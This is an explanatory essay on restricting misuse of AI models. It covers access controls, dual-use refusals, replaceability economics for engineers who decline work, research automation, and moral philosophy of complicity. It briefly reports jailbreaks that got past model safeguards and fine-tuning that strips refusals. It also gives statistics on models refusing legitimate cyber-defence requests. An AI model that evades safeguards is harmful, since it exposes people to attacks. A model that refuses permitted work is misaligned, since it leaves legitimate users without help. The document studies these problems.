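# Restricting misuse of powerful AI models: access controls and the limits of individual refusal

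## What misuse is, and where access to a model can be restricted

Misuse of an AI model means deliberately using it to cause harm. For example, a fraudster might use a model to clone an executive's voice and trick a clerk into making a bank transfer, or an intruder might have one write code to break into a computer system. Restricting access is one way to prevent misuse, and it can begin long before anyone sends the model a request. Engineers can decline to build a dangerous model. A company can keep a finished model to itself, or offer it only to customers whose identity and purpose it has checked, and then monitor their use. A government can require its permission before a release. All of these measures are imperfect, and all face the objection that someone else will supply what one person or company withholds.

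*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the evidence to which over 100 experts contributed, divides the risks of general-purpose AI into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. Misuse includes fraud and other crimes that rely on generated text, voices and images, along with manipulation, cyberattacks, and help with biological or chemical weapons. Malfunctions are unintended failures, such as inventing a fact, writing faulty code or, in the extreme case, operating outside anyone's control. Systemic risks, such as falling demand for junior writers, arise from widespread adoption and can occur even when nobody misuses the system and its answers are sound.

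Misuse differs from malfunction in that a person intends the harm. A chatbot that gives a parent the wrong dose of a medicine has malfunctioned. If a poisoner asks the same chatbot for a lethal dose and gets a correct answer, the poisoner has misused it. An identity check may deter the poisoner but won't help the parent, who needs a more accurate model. The distinction is not always clear. A model's ability to persuade can help a scammer, and it can also make users of a companion app dependent on the app without anyone having planned that. Bengio and colleagues treat both under one heading.

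By late 2026, AI models are powerful and widely used. The best can work on complex tasks alone for hours or even days, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, according to an October report included in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users at the start of November, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026).

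### Who holds the weights

A modern AI model is a network of simple processing units arranged in layers, and each connection between units has a strength, stored as a number called a weight. During training, the developer's software runs enormous amounts of text, images or code through the network and adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and almost everything the model can do is stored in the resulting file of weights. Anyone with the file and large enough computers can run the model. They can also change how it behaves by training it further on their own examples, which is called fine-tuning.

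Under hosted access, the model's weights stay on the provider's computers. Customers send requests over the internet, either in an app or through a programming interface that connects the model to their own software. (Bengio and colleagues use "hosted access" only for apps.) Some providers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model without receiving the weights. Since every request passes through the provider's machines, the provider can ask customers to identify themselves, record their requests and close their accounts. It can train the model to decline some requests, and add a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it flags as harmful. It can also fix a flaw for every user at once, or switch the model off. Companies with closed models usually combine several of these measures, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*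 (2026) lists training, classifiers and the enforcement of usage policies as the common combination.

Hosting a model gives the provider only partial control over its use. The provider sees the words of a request but not the reason for it, and cannot see what the customer does with the answer. Users sometimes get harmful answers from a guarded model by rephrasing the request or splitting the task into harmless-looking parts. Competitors can train their own models on the answers, a practice called distillation. A thief could also copy the weights, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case up to December 2025.

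An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Before publishing the weights, the developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to decline certain requests, test what happens when someone tries to undo that training, and attach licence conditions. After publication, the developer has very few options. It cannot see who runs the model or for what purpose, make anyone install a corrected version, or recall existing copies. Websites that host the weights can remove them, which hinders casual users, but copies on private disks remain, and a motivated user can fine-tune the model to stop refusing.

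There are still good reasons to publish weights. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines and keep patient records on site, researchers can study the model's internals, and developers can adapt it to a language too small to interest a large company. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) acknowledges that publishing the weights of some models might enable acute misuse, even with safeguards, while keeping others closed might hinder open science or concentrate a great deal of power.

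### Requests that defenders and attackers word alike

A provider that hosts its model can refuse any request, but knowing which ones to refuse is harder because many of the abilities that worry people are dual-use, meaning that they serve both protection and attack. Finding flaws in software is the standard example, and OpenAI gives "find vulnerabilities in my code" as a request that could come from either side. A programmer might send it before shipping a product, then fix whatever turns up. An intruder who has copied the same code off a company's server can send the same request and use the same correct answer to look for a way in.

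Models' refusals have tended to depend on the user's stated purpose, which is the easiest part of a request to fake. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) gave three frontier models (models about as capable as the best of their time) two requests for identical actions that differed only in their opening words. All three models refused the request that stated a malicious purpose, which a sensible attacker would leave out, and carried out the other.

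Refusals based on guesses about a user's intent also block legitimate defenders. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests for help from students at the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused, deflected or answered only in generalities 12.2% of the time. The rate was 30.5% for requests with words such as "exploit" or "payload", against 11.2% for the rest. It was also higher when students said they had permission or were on the defending team (21.8%) than when they did not (11.6%). Some of that gap may come from riskier requests, but when the researchers removed the claim of permission and kept the tasks the same, the rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. The models date from 2024, so these rates are out of date, but the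 underlying problem is harder to fix because attackers also claim permission.

Biology has the same difficulty. In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) gives the example of a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might ask it, or someone who wants a virus to escape the immune system. A provider that refuses to answer, to avoid helping the second person, also turns away the researcher. Wybitul concludes that the provider needs facts about the person asking, which it has to get from outside the conversation, through an identity check, an employer or a biosafety certificate.

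Linder and colleagues respond differently to the same ambiguity. They would have the provider set the stated purpose aside and grade an answer by how much of an attack it would carry out, how much damage could follow, how much expertise it would replace, how useful it is to defenders, and how often they need it. This fits with Wybitul's proposal, which also sorts answers by risk before asking anyone for credentials. A provider that wants to check identities only where it matters needs some such grading.

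### One model family, from building to government order

Claude Mythos and Claude Fable are closely related models from Anthropic, and in the spring of 2026 they went through nearly every point at which someone can restrict access. *AISN #75*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter issue from June 2026, covers most of these events.

The first decision is whether to build the model at all. An engineer can decline to work on it, and the company can decline to train it or can train it without the material that would make it dangerous. Anthropic chose to build. In an essay of 4 June, it wrote that having the option to slow or pause frontier AI development would be good for the world, but it indicated that it would not pause alone because that would give the least cautious developers a chance to catch up.

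Once a model is finished, the developer decides how widely to release it. It can use the model only internally, give access to successively larger groups (staged release), offer hosted access to everyone, or publish the weights. In April Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too good at finding software flaws for general release, so it gave access only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing.

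That choice requires somebody to vet users and decide who counts as trustworthy. On 9 June Anthropic gave the public Fable 5, with safeguards, and gave a small number of trusted organisations Mythos 5, a version without the strict limits on biology and hacking.

From then on, the provider can monitor use and block requests as they arrive. Through monitoring, AI companies have found criminal and state-linked groups using their models in cyberattacks. However, researchers at Amazon reportedly found a jailbreak for Fable, a way of phrasing requests that gets past the safeguards, and used it to access hacking abilities that Fable should have withheld. Anthropic acknowledged the weakness but replied that probably no developer can yet make a model perfectly resistant, and that Fable's safeguards were substantially more effective than those of any earlier model. The Center for AI Safety remained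 concerned that a guarded version that users can easily jailbreak might carry much the same risk as the unguarded version, which Anthropic itself had thought too dangerous to release.

Governments can intervene at any stage. Under licensing in the strict sense, they intervene early, by legally requiring permission to develop or release a model. The US government intervened later with Anthropic's model Fable. In an executive order the week before Fable's release, it had asked companies to give it new models 30 days before general release. On 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic announced that the government had ordered it to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff in the United States. To comply, the company suspended Fable for every customer.

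Anthropic could suspend access only because it held the weights. If it had published them on 9 June, a suspension three days later would not have affected the copies already on other people's machines.

### If one person or company declines

Someone can refuse at any of these points, but someone else may then agree. An engineer who resigns can be replaced, and a company that withholds a model has rivals that may release one. A customer who fails an identity check or loses an account can try another provider or download an open-weight model. A developer who cannot get a licence in one country can try another country.

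Whether a refusal reduces harm therefore depends on its counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happens if someone acts and what would have happened otherwise. *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the example of a bystander at an accident who pushes the paramedics aside and revives an injured person. The bystander damages the person's spine, which the better-trained paramedics would not have done. The bystander appears to have saved a life, but the paramedics would have saved it anyway, so the bystander's counterfactual effect is the spinal injury.

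The paramedics were a replacement, ready to do the work themselves. Someone who refuses to do harmful work can also be replaced. Suppose a shopkeeper refuses to sell spirits to a man who is already drunk. If the shop next door sells him the same bottle a minute later, replacement is complete and the refusal has made no difference to his evening. But if the next shop is an hour's walk away, he may give up, find it shut, or sober up on the way.

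How much it helps to restrict access to an AI model depends partly on how soon people can get a similar model elsewhere. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months, on an index that combines many tests of ability. On that estimate, a company that withholds a model might give defenders a few months to repair their software before any downloadable equivalent arrives. An index of general ability is only a rough guide to any one dangerous skill, which could spread faster or slower. Bengio and colleagues use the term "marginal risk" for how much releasing a new model raises the danger beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose.

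The argument from replacement is easy to overstate. 80,000 Hours, which did much to popularise it among people choosing careers, acknowledged this in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). Its staff pointed out that the argument shows only that a person's true effect is smaller than it looks, not how much smaller. If a large harm is halved, the remaining harm is still large. They admitted that in the early days they had sometimes suggested that a person's direct effect in a job is typically close to zero, and had used this as a partial defence of taking jobs that might do harm.

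## What changes when one person declines to build a system

When an engineer turns down a job building a dangerous AI model, the company loses that person's work and starts looking for someone else. Some of the work still gets done, and how much depends on who else could do it, how soon they could start, and whether the company fills the post.

### The surgeon and the next candidate

80,000 Hours used to introduce the replacement argument with the example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If the surgeon had chosen a different career, someone else would probably have taken the post and many of those patients would have lived anyway, so the surgeon's choice of career likely saved fewer than 100 lives.

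*Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2014) gives a similar case. Sophie, a charity worker in a poor country, saves ten lives a week. Many people want her job, and the next best candidate would save nine, so her taking it saves one extra life a week. MacAskill makes the same comparison for harmful work. If Sophie became an engineer at a petrochemical company, she would probably cause no more carbon emissions than whoever would have had the job instead. By that reasoning, an engineer who refuses to work on a dangerous AI model barely slows its development.

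Both examples assume that someone fills the post. MacAskill acknowledges in a footnote that replacement can be considerably more complicated. In a later estimate he assumes, more cautiously, that half the benefit of a charity job would happen without the person who took it.

In 2015, 80,000 Hours explained why it no longer gave much weight to the argument that if one person turns down a job, someone else will do it. An employer may not find anyone else at the same salary. If it does, it gets its second choice, who is often much worse at the job. And when the first choice accepts, the second choice is free to work somewhere else, which has effects of its own. Since these effects are so hard to estimate, 80,000 Hours suggested that candidates ask an employer what it would do if it couldn't hire them. It also apologised, partly because the argument might have discouraged people from joining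 organisations that do a lot of good.

### How many jobs disappear

When one person stays out of an occupation, employers have to raise pay slightly to fill the gap. The higher pay attracts some people who would otherwise have worked elsewhere, but it also leads some employers to make do with fewer staff. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (2014) works through this model for the opposite case, in which someone joins an occupation.

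The result depends on how strongly workers and employers react to pay. The elasticity of labour supply, Es, is the percentage by which the number of people willing to do the work rises when pay rises by 1%. The elasticity of labour demand, Ed, is the percentage by which the number of workers that employers want falls when pay rises by 1%. (Economists usually write the demand elasticity as a negative number, and Ed is its size.)

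In an occupation with 1,000 engineers, where the elasticity of labor supply (Es) is 1.5 and the elasticity of labor demand (Ed) is 0.5, a 1% pay rise would attract 15 more engineers and lead employers to cut 5 posts, closing a gap of 20. If one engineer leaves, a 0.05% rise is enough to close the gap, because it attracts 0.75 of an engineer and removes 0.25 of a post.

The same steps work for any number of workers, N. After one departure, pay has to rise by x%, where

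N × (Es + Ed) × x / 100 = 1

The number of posts that disappear, k, is N × Ed × x / 100. Substituting for x gives

k = Ed / (Es + Ed)

N cancels out, so the size of the occupation doesn't matter. In *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, Kuhn uses the same fraction for the share of the gains from an extra applicant that goes to workers rather than employers.

If few outsiders can do the work, k, the fraction of a post lost when one engineer leaves, is larger. Suppose the elasticity of supply (Es) is only 0.2 and the elasticity of demand (Ed) is still 0.5. In a workforce of 1,000, a 1% pay rise then attracts 2 engineers and removes 5 posts, which together offset 7 departures. A single departure therefore removes 5/7 of a post, or about 0.71.

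If 1,000 departures would remove 250 posts, one departure removes a quarter of a post on average. Most departures change nothing, because each raises pay by only a twentieth of a percent, but occasionally one leads an employer to drop a vacancy.

In this model k lies between 0 and 1, and it is one half when the two elasticities are equal. 80,000 Hours considered an existing estimate of 0.6 reasonable for qualified doctors in Britain. It put k close to 0 for medical students, because the number of training places is roughly fixed and someone else takes any place a student gives up. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, commenting on Kuhn's post, suggested a range of 0.2 to 0.8 for ordinary job markets.

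The elasticities are hard to measure. Two studies estimated how readily nurses move to an individual hospital when it raises pay. One put the supply elasticity between 1.3 and 3.8, and the other put it at 0.1. With Ed at 0.5, those estimates would make k anything from 0.12 to 0.83. A job seeker is unlikely to find any published estimate for the market they are entering.

The model also assumes that employers respond to pay, and some may hire differently. Kuhn says the trading firm Jane Street, for example, hires every qualified person it can find. Such a firm has no queue of suitable people to replace someone it loses, so k is 1. Paul Christiano disagreed in a comment on the post. He expected firms to lower their standards a little when people leave the field and raise them when it gets crowded, which would bring the effect back towards the ordinary market result.

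### How much work is lost

A departure removes k of a post on average, so it brings in 1 − k of a replacement. The work lost is the leaver's own output minus the part that the replacement supplies:

work lost = own output − (1 − k) × replacement's output

Suppose the engineer who refuses would have produced 1.2 units of work a year and a typical replacement would produce 1.0. The loss then depends mainly on k.

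| Job market | k | Work lost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of posts, all filled | 0 | 0.20 |
| Es 1.5, Ed 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Es 0.2, Ed 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.91 |

In MacAskill's example, which corresponds to the first row, Sophie is certain to be replaced by someone slightly worse. If k were 0.25 instead, her absence would lead to 10 − 0.75 × 9 = 3.25 more deaths a week, more than three times his figure.

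The loss can also be negative. An engineer with doubts about a project might work slowly and produce only 0.7 units, while a keen replacement produces 1.0. With k at 0.25, the company would get 0.05 units more done after the engineer refused. MacAskill makes a similar point about the petrochemical job, where someone who worries about the climate might find ways to emit less than the person who would otherwise have been hired. Staying in the job would then do less harm than leaving it to the replacement.

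### What the formula leaves out

The formula compares the job market before someone leaves with the market after pay and hiring have settled. In between, the job may be unfilled. If a company takes six months to find an equally good engineer, it loses half a year of one engineer's work even when k is 0.

The effect of a refusal also depends on what the people who change jobs would otherwise have done. A researcher who leaves one AI company for a rival does much the same work there, so the field may lose almost nothing. The researcher's replacement also leaves a vacancy behind. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, calls this chain of replacements the "Iteration Effect". If the chain draws someone from a team that protects hospital networks, and nobody suitable fills the post, then refusing to build a hacking tool has weakened the hospitals' defences.

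The effect of a refusal also depends on the job. AI companies employ people to protect model weights from theft and to plan safe releases. If one of them refuses to work and the company can't find a good replacement, misuse becomes easier. The formula counts lost work whether or not that work was harmful.

Employees can also influence what a company does, and they lose some of that influence when they leave. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that OpenAI researchers and other staff say they helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with lawmakers in several states. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Executives had other reasons to change course, including a growing political backlash against AI. Still, an engineer who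 never joins can't take part in such arguments, and a credible threat to leave may achieve more than leaving.

Supply and demand may not be a useful model for very specialised work, which may include some jobs in AI. If only five people know how to do something and none of them is looking for a job, a small pay rise won't produce a sixth. In such cases, 80,000 Hours advises dropping the model and assuming that each person who takes the job adds close to one worker.

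### How scarce AI researchers are

Top AI researchers are in extremely short supply, Curi reports, and in 2025 companies offered the most sought-after ones pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Ordinary staff also seem stretched. TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs* describes weeks-long development pushes at OpenAI and Anthropic that some employees say take more than 90 hours a week. A company that could easily hire more suitable people would have less need for such long hours, although new staff can't always help with a tight deadline.

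These researchers' high pay suggests that few people can do the work, so Es is low, which raises k. It also suggests that companies would rather pay enormous sums than do without a researcher, so Ed is low too, which reduces k. High pay alone therefore doesn't show that k is close to 1. According to 80,000 Hours' economic analysis, demand is likely to be inelastic wherever the work depends mainly on people's knowledge, because employers can't easily substitute anything else. If both elasticities were 0.1, k would be 0.5, but if Es were 0.02 instead, k would be 0.83.

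For the very best researchers, though, the exact value of k may hardly matter. Suppose a researcher produces 5 units of work a year and the best available replacement produces 1. The company loses 4 units if it always finds that replacement and 5 if it finds nobody, so almost all the loss comes from the difference in quality. These figures are invented, but companies are unlikely to offer hundreds of millions of dollars to someone they could replace with an equally good candidate at ordinary pay.

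A less exceptional engineer is easier to replace, and many people apply to AI companies. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially updated August 2024) still considers the replacement argument weak. Someone who gets an offer is probably better at the job than the next candidate, and high salaries and fast hiring suggest that a lack of talent holds these companies back, so adding a skilled person should increase the amount of work that gets done. The pay and hiring evidence is indirect and covers companies as a whole, so it is weak evidence of how replaceable a particular engineer is.

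The guide draws on three surveys of people 80,000 Hours regards as experts, and its overall recommendation is "it's complicated". It suggests avoiding most jobs at frontier companies, including sales, fundraising and work on more powerful models, unless the applicant has great confidence in the company's leadership. It is more positive about jobs in safety research, security and some policy work. It recommends that people who do join keep enough savings, and enough friends outside the company, to be able to leave.

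One expert gave a different reason why a single person hardly matters. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large AI research conference, in 2021, so one more researcher would increase the total by only 1/6,000. The expert thought that what this person learned could help safety more than their work advanced AI. This argument doesn't depend on replacement, since it would hold even if k were 1. But it counts every author equally, and a company wouldn't pay one researcher hundreds of millions of dollars for an average contribution. A tiny share of a very large harm may also still be large. 80,000 Hours thinks the argument has some merit but is wary of it because people can use it to justify unethical actions.

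### When AI does the research

Until recently, a company short of researchers had to hire more people or do less research. Now it can also give some of the work to AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. If agents can do most of what a departing researcher did, that researcher's refusal has less effect.

AI models already do much of the work of building AI systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company added to its codebase in May 2026. In April, Claude Mythos Preview was told to speed up code that trains a small AI model, and it achieved an average speed-up of about 52 times. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to achieve a speed-up of 4 times. In another experiment, agents studied whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about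 a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could achieve. The agents closed 97% of the gap, using about $18,000 of computing and 800 hours of combined working time, although people had chosen the problem and decided how to score it.

By August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, according to the company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Leading a task means doing most of it from a general instruction while people supervise. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July records, sorted them into categories, and had Claude models investigate and grade how much of each kind of work AI did. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work,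 but did none of it entirely by itself. The evaluation organisation METR also found rapid improvement when it tested public models on abilities relevant to AI research (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

OpenAI's agents are better at some research tasks than others. In November the company reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that its agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex tasks that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model. So OpenAI could more easily do without someone who mainly watches training runs than without someone who writes inference code.

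However, subtracting 46% from the effect of a refusal would be wrong, because a company that can profitably use more agents will want to run them whether or not a particular researcher joins. The refusal frees the computing that this researcher would have used, which can be a lot. Udinmwen reports agent bills of up to $23,000 a day for top researchers. The company loses little if colleagues can use that computing equally well, but more if they have no good ideas for it or no time to check the results.

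AI can also increase the output a company loses when someone refuses. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. If everyone's output did quadruple, then in the earlier example with k at 0.25, the engineer's output would rise from 1.2 to 4.8 and the replacement's from 1.0 to 4.0, so the loss would grow from 0.45 to 1.8. But their colleagues would also produce four times as much, so the loss would be the same share of the company's total as before.

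That share grows only if the person who refuses gets more out of AI than the replacement would, and there is some evidence that skilled people do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent and found that Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. If AI raised the expert's output to 6.0 and the replacement's to 4.0, the loss would be 3.0. As a share of the company's total, that is about two thirds more than before AI. But more work per instruction isn't necessarily more useful work, so the real advantage could be smaller.

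OpenAI's figures for how much its agents work don't settle this either. In September its research organisation was running agents for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a person worked. As Popular AI (2026) points out in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, this measures how long the agents ran, not how much they discovered.

For now, people still make the decisions that are hardest to hand over. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that they set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. Anthropic also considers this people's main advantage, but the advantage is shrinking. Its researchers collected 129 moments when a person had taken a research session in an unhelpful direction, and asked several Claude models what they would have done next. A separate Claude model, which could see how each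 session turned out, preferred the best model's suggestion to the person's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This suggests that a company will be able to replace more of a researcher's judgement than it could a year ago, but it doesn't show that Claude has better judgement in general, because the person had gone wrong in every case.

Automation could also weaken refusals by reducing the number of people a company needs. If a project takes 1,000 engineers, the company has to find 1,000 who are willing to work on it. If 20 can direct enough agents to do the same work, the company can choose 20 who have no objection. Each of them would be harder to replace at short notice, so a sudden resignation could still be disruptive. But someone who declined at the start would probably make less difference, because the company would have many more people to choose from than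 it needed.

OpenAI says it has built the equivalent of a research intern that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* tells employees of frontier AI companies that they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon".

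## Whether it is right to build what someone else would build anyway

An engineer might think it wrong to take a job on a dangerous project even while accepting that refusing would barely slow it. Philosophers have argued about such cases for decades, mostly using weapons research as their example.

### George and the keener chemist

In *Utilitarianism* (Smart and Williams, 1973), Smart defends and Williams attacks the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare overall. Williams imagines a chemist called George who has just finished his doctorate and can't find work. George is in poor health, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The older man replies that the research will continue even if George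 refuses. The job would go to another young chemist who has no such scruples and would probably push the research along faster. The older man is making the offer partly because that chemist's zeal alarms him.

If George refuses, his family stays poor and the research speeds up. Utilitarianism implies that he should accept the job. Williams thinks accepting would be wrong, and he complains that utilitarians treat it as obviously right.

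Williams objects to what he calls negative responsibility, the idea that people are responsible for any worse outcome they knowingly fail to prevent. On that view, George would be responsible for the other chemist's extra research. In another of Williams's examples, a captain is about to have 20 captives shot, but offers to free 19 of them if a traveller called Jim will shoot one himself. If Jim refuses, a soldier called Pedro will kill all 20. Williams grants that the deaths would be an outcome of Jim's refusal, but argues that Jim would not have made them happen, since Pedro would have killed the captives for reasons of his own. Williams thinks each of us is specially responsible for what we ourselves do.

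Integrity, as Williams uses the word, is the connection between people's actions and the convictions they have built their lives around. A utilitarian counts George's opposition to these weapons as one source of satisfaction among many, and expects him to set it aside whenever other people's plans change the total. Williams considers this demand absurd. Adding George's guilt to the calculation wouldn't help, because he would feel guilty only if he believed he had done wrong. If the calculation without the guilt favours taking the job, a consistent utilitarian has to regard the guilt as irrational.

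Williams doesn't say how much harm a person may allow for the sake of integrity. He suspects the utilitarian is right about Jim, though not obviously right. His argument also depends on what a person happens to care about, so it may explain why George should refuse, but it gives the other chemist, who has no objection to the work, no reason to do the same.

Jonathan Glover defended the opposing view, consequentialism, which judges acts by their results. Glover (2003), in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish translation of his 1975 essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", discusses the novelist Solzhenitsyn's resolve that lies may come into the world, but not through him. Glover worries that people who live by this principle avoid doing wrong themselves while others suffer as a result.

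Glover also doubts that people lose their integrity when they overrule a moral feeling. Someone may recoil from experiments on animals, then consider what medicine gains from them and decide that the first reaction was excessive. Some guilt deserves no weight at all, such as the guilt an atheist who was brought up to go to church feels about staying in bed on Sunday. Glover admits that refusing to shoot can show an admirable character, but he thinks admirable people sometimes make the wrong choice. If Jim said he simply couldn't do it, we would see a fine trait that had too strong a hold on him. If he said he was letting 19 people die to preserve his integrity, we would think him too concerned with his own virtue.

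This reply is stronger against Jim than against George. By refusing, Jim would let 19 people die in front of him, whereas George would speed up a research programme by an unknown amount, with unknown results.

### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

Glover's essay begins with a scientist who agrees that his country would do better not to develop chemical weapons, but works on them because someone else would if he didn't. His argument has four steps:

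1. An act is wrong only if its consequences are worse than those of not doing it.
2. If I refuse to build this weapon, someone else will build it.
3. So the consequences of my building it are no worse than those of my refusing.
4. So it is not wrong for me to build it.

Glover points out that the argument that someone else would do it anyway would excuse almost anything, because someone will always be willing to work as a hired killer or run a gas chamber at Belsen. Few people would accept the argument from them, but it is hard to refute, especially for anyone who judges acts by their consequences.

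The argument combines three questions that need separate answers. The first is whether refusing would reduce harm, which is largely a matter of fact. The second is whether taking part can be wrong even if refusing would change nothing. The third is whether the existence of a willing replacement excuses the builder.

### Whether refusing reduces harm

Glover lists several ways a scientist's refusal to build a weapon could change the total consequences, even if someone else is certain to build it. The scientist could look for more useful research, which the other candidates might not care about doing. Refusing on moral grounds may also slightly lower the standing of weapons work among colleagues, whereas a candidate who merely fails to get the job has no such effect. The scientist can also campaign against such work without looking like a hypocrite.

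A scientist who took the job in order to do it slowly would have to deceive people every day, and Glover thinks it is hard to confine deceit to one part of one's life. Self-disgust could also weaken the self-respect that people need to behave well.

Glover uses the term "spirals" for effects that reinforce themselves. When people stop buying a currency, confidence in it falls, so even fewer people buy it. Refusals might spread in a similar way if each made the next one easier. But Glover accepts that, despite such effects, an unknown scientist with a large family and no other prospects may do more good by taking the job. Williams likewise doubts that George is prominent enough for anyone to follow his example.

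Other harms build up from thousands of small contributions, and each contributor can say that one more makes no difference. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, answers by calculating expected value, which means multiplying the value of each possible result by its probability and adding these together. His main example is a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens for every 25 sold. Customers don't know how many others will buy a chicken that day, so each faces a 1 in 25 chance that the total will be an exact multiple of 25, in which case one purchase fewer would have meant one crate fewer. Each purchase therefore has a 1 in 25 chance of making 25 more chickens suffer, which on average comes to one chicken.

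The same calculation works for larger numbers. Suppose that many factories each release a little poison, and that every 1,000 releases make another 1,000 people ill. If a factory owner has no idea what the total will be, the expected cost of one release is

1/1,000 × 1,000 people = 1 person made ill

Most releases make no difference, but by this calculation the owner has as much reason to hold back as if the release were certain to make one person ill.

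The answer is one person only because the chance and the harm cancel out. An owner who knows that there will be exactly 67,400 releases also knows that 67,399 would make just as many people ill, so the expected harm from one more release is zero. Kagan accepts this, leaving aside any influence the act may have on other people. If the owner has reason to put the chance that the total will be an exact multiple of 1,000 at 1 in 100, the expected harm rises to ten people. Small chances can still matter. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, asks whether a nuclear engineer could reasonably ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people, and thinks most of us would say no.

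The calculation also changes when someone else steps in. Kagan assumes that a customer who walks away reduces the number of purchases by one. If a factory owner turns down an order and a competitor fills it, releasing the same amount of poison, the refusal prevents no illness. If that happens three times out of four, the expected number of people spared by refusing falls from one to a quarter. Kagan's argument is a good answer to "my contribution is too small to matter", but not to "someone else will do it". To answer the second objection, the engineer needs to estimate how much work a replacement would supply.

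### Harms without an obvious threshold

In some cases there may be no threshold at which one more contribution makes a large difference. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, takes an example from Parfit in which 10,000 people each have a pint of water, and 10,000 men in the desert are in agony from thirst. A cart will share out the water equally. One more pint gives each man no more than an extra drop, which seems too little for him to feel. If no single pint brings noticeable relief, adding one doesn't have even a small chance of producing a large benefit.

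Kagan argues that many acts can't cause harm together unless at least one of them makes a difference. He imagines a victim attached to a torture machine with 1,000 switches, each of which increases the current very slightly. The victim reports no pain when every switch is off and terrible pain when every switch is on. If no switch ever changed how the victim felt, the report could never change. So at least one switch must make a difference, and anyone who flips a switch might be flipping that one.

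In a 2011 reply to Kagan, Nefsky argued that although the victim's reports must change somewhere, it doesn't follow that any single switch makes the pain worse. Kagan considers a similar objection and answers that people can miss small differences when they compare two neighbouring states directly. They might still notice that the 67th state feels different from no current at all, while the 66th does not.

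Parfit thinks that pain can become worse by an amount too small to notice. Glover also thinks tiny effects matter. He imagines a hundred bandits who each steal a villager's lunch and then feel guilty. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from each of 100 bowls of 100 beans. Nobody could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed no one, yet all the villagers go hungry. Glover concludes that if it takes 100 such acts to cause a noticeable harm, each act causes a hundredth of that harm.

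Nefsky's own solution (2017) is that an act can help bring about a result without determining whether it happens. Adding a pint can help if the men might otherwise stay thirsty partly because too few people gave water. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, observes that people already think this way about elections. A Hillary Clinton supporter might see her own vote as real progress towards a victory without thinking that it would decide the result.

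On Nefsky's account, one scientist's refusal can help to end a weapons programme if the programme might fail because too many scientists refuse. If willing replacements are certain to fill every post, the programme can't fail that way, and this reason to refuse disappears. Fanciullo, in *What is the point of helping?*, argues that the account gives the wrong results in some cases, and that even if people sometimes have a reason to act when they can't make a difference, it isn't the reason Nefsky gives.

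### Whether taking part is wrong anyway

Parfit agrees that we should usually look at what an act changes. In his example, four rescuers can save 100 trapped miners, and a fifth person is ready to replace any rescuer who leaves. One of the four could leave and save ten other people without help, and should, because the miners will survive either way.

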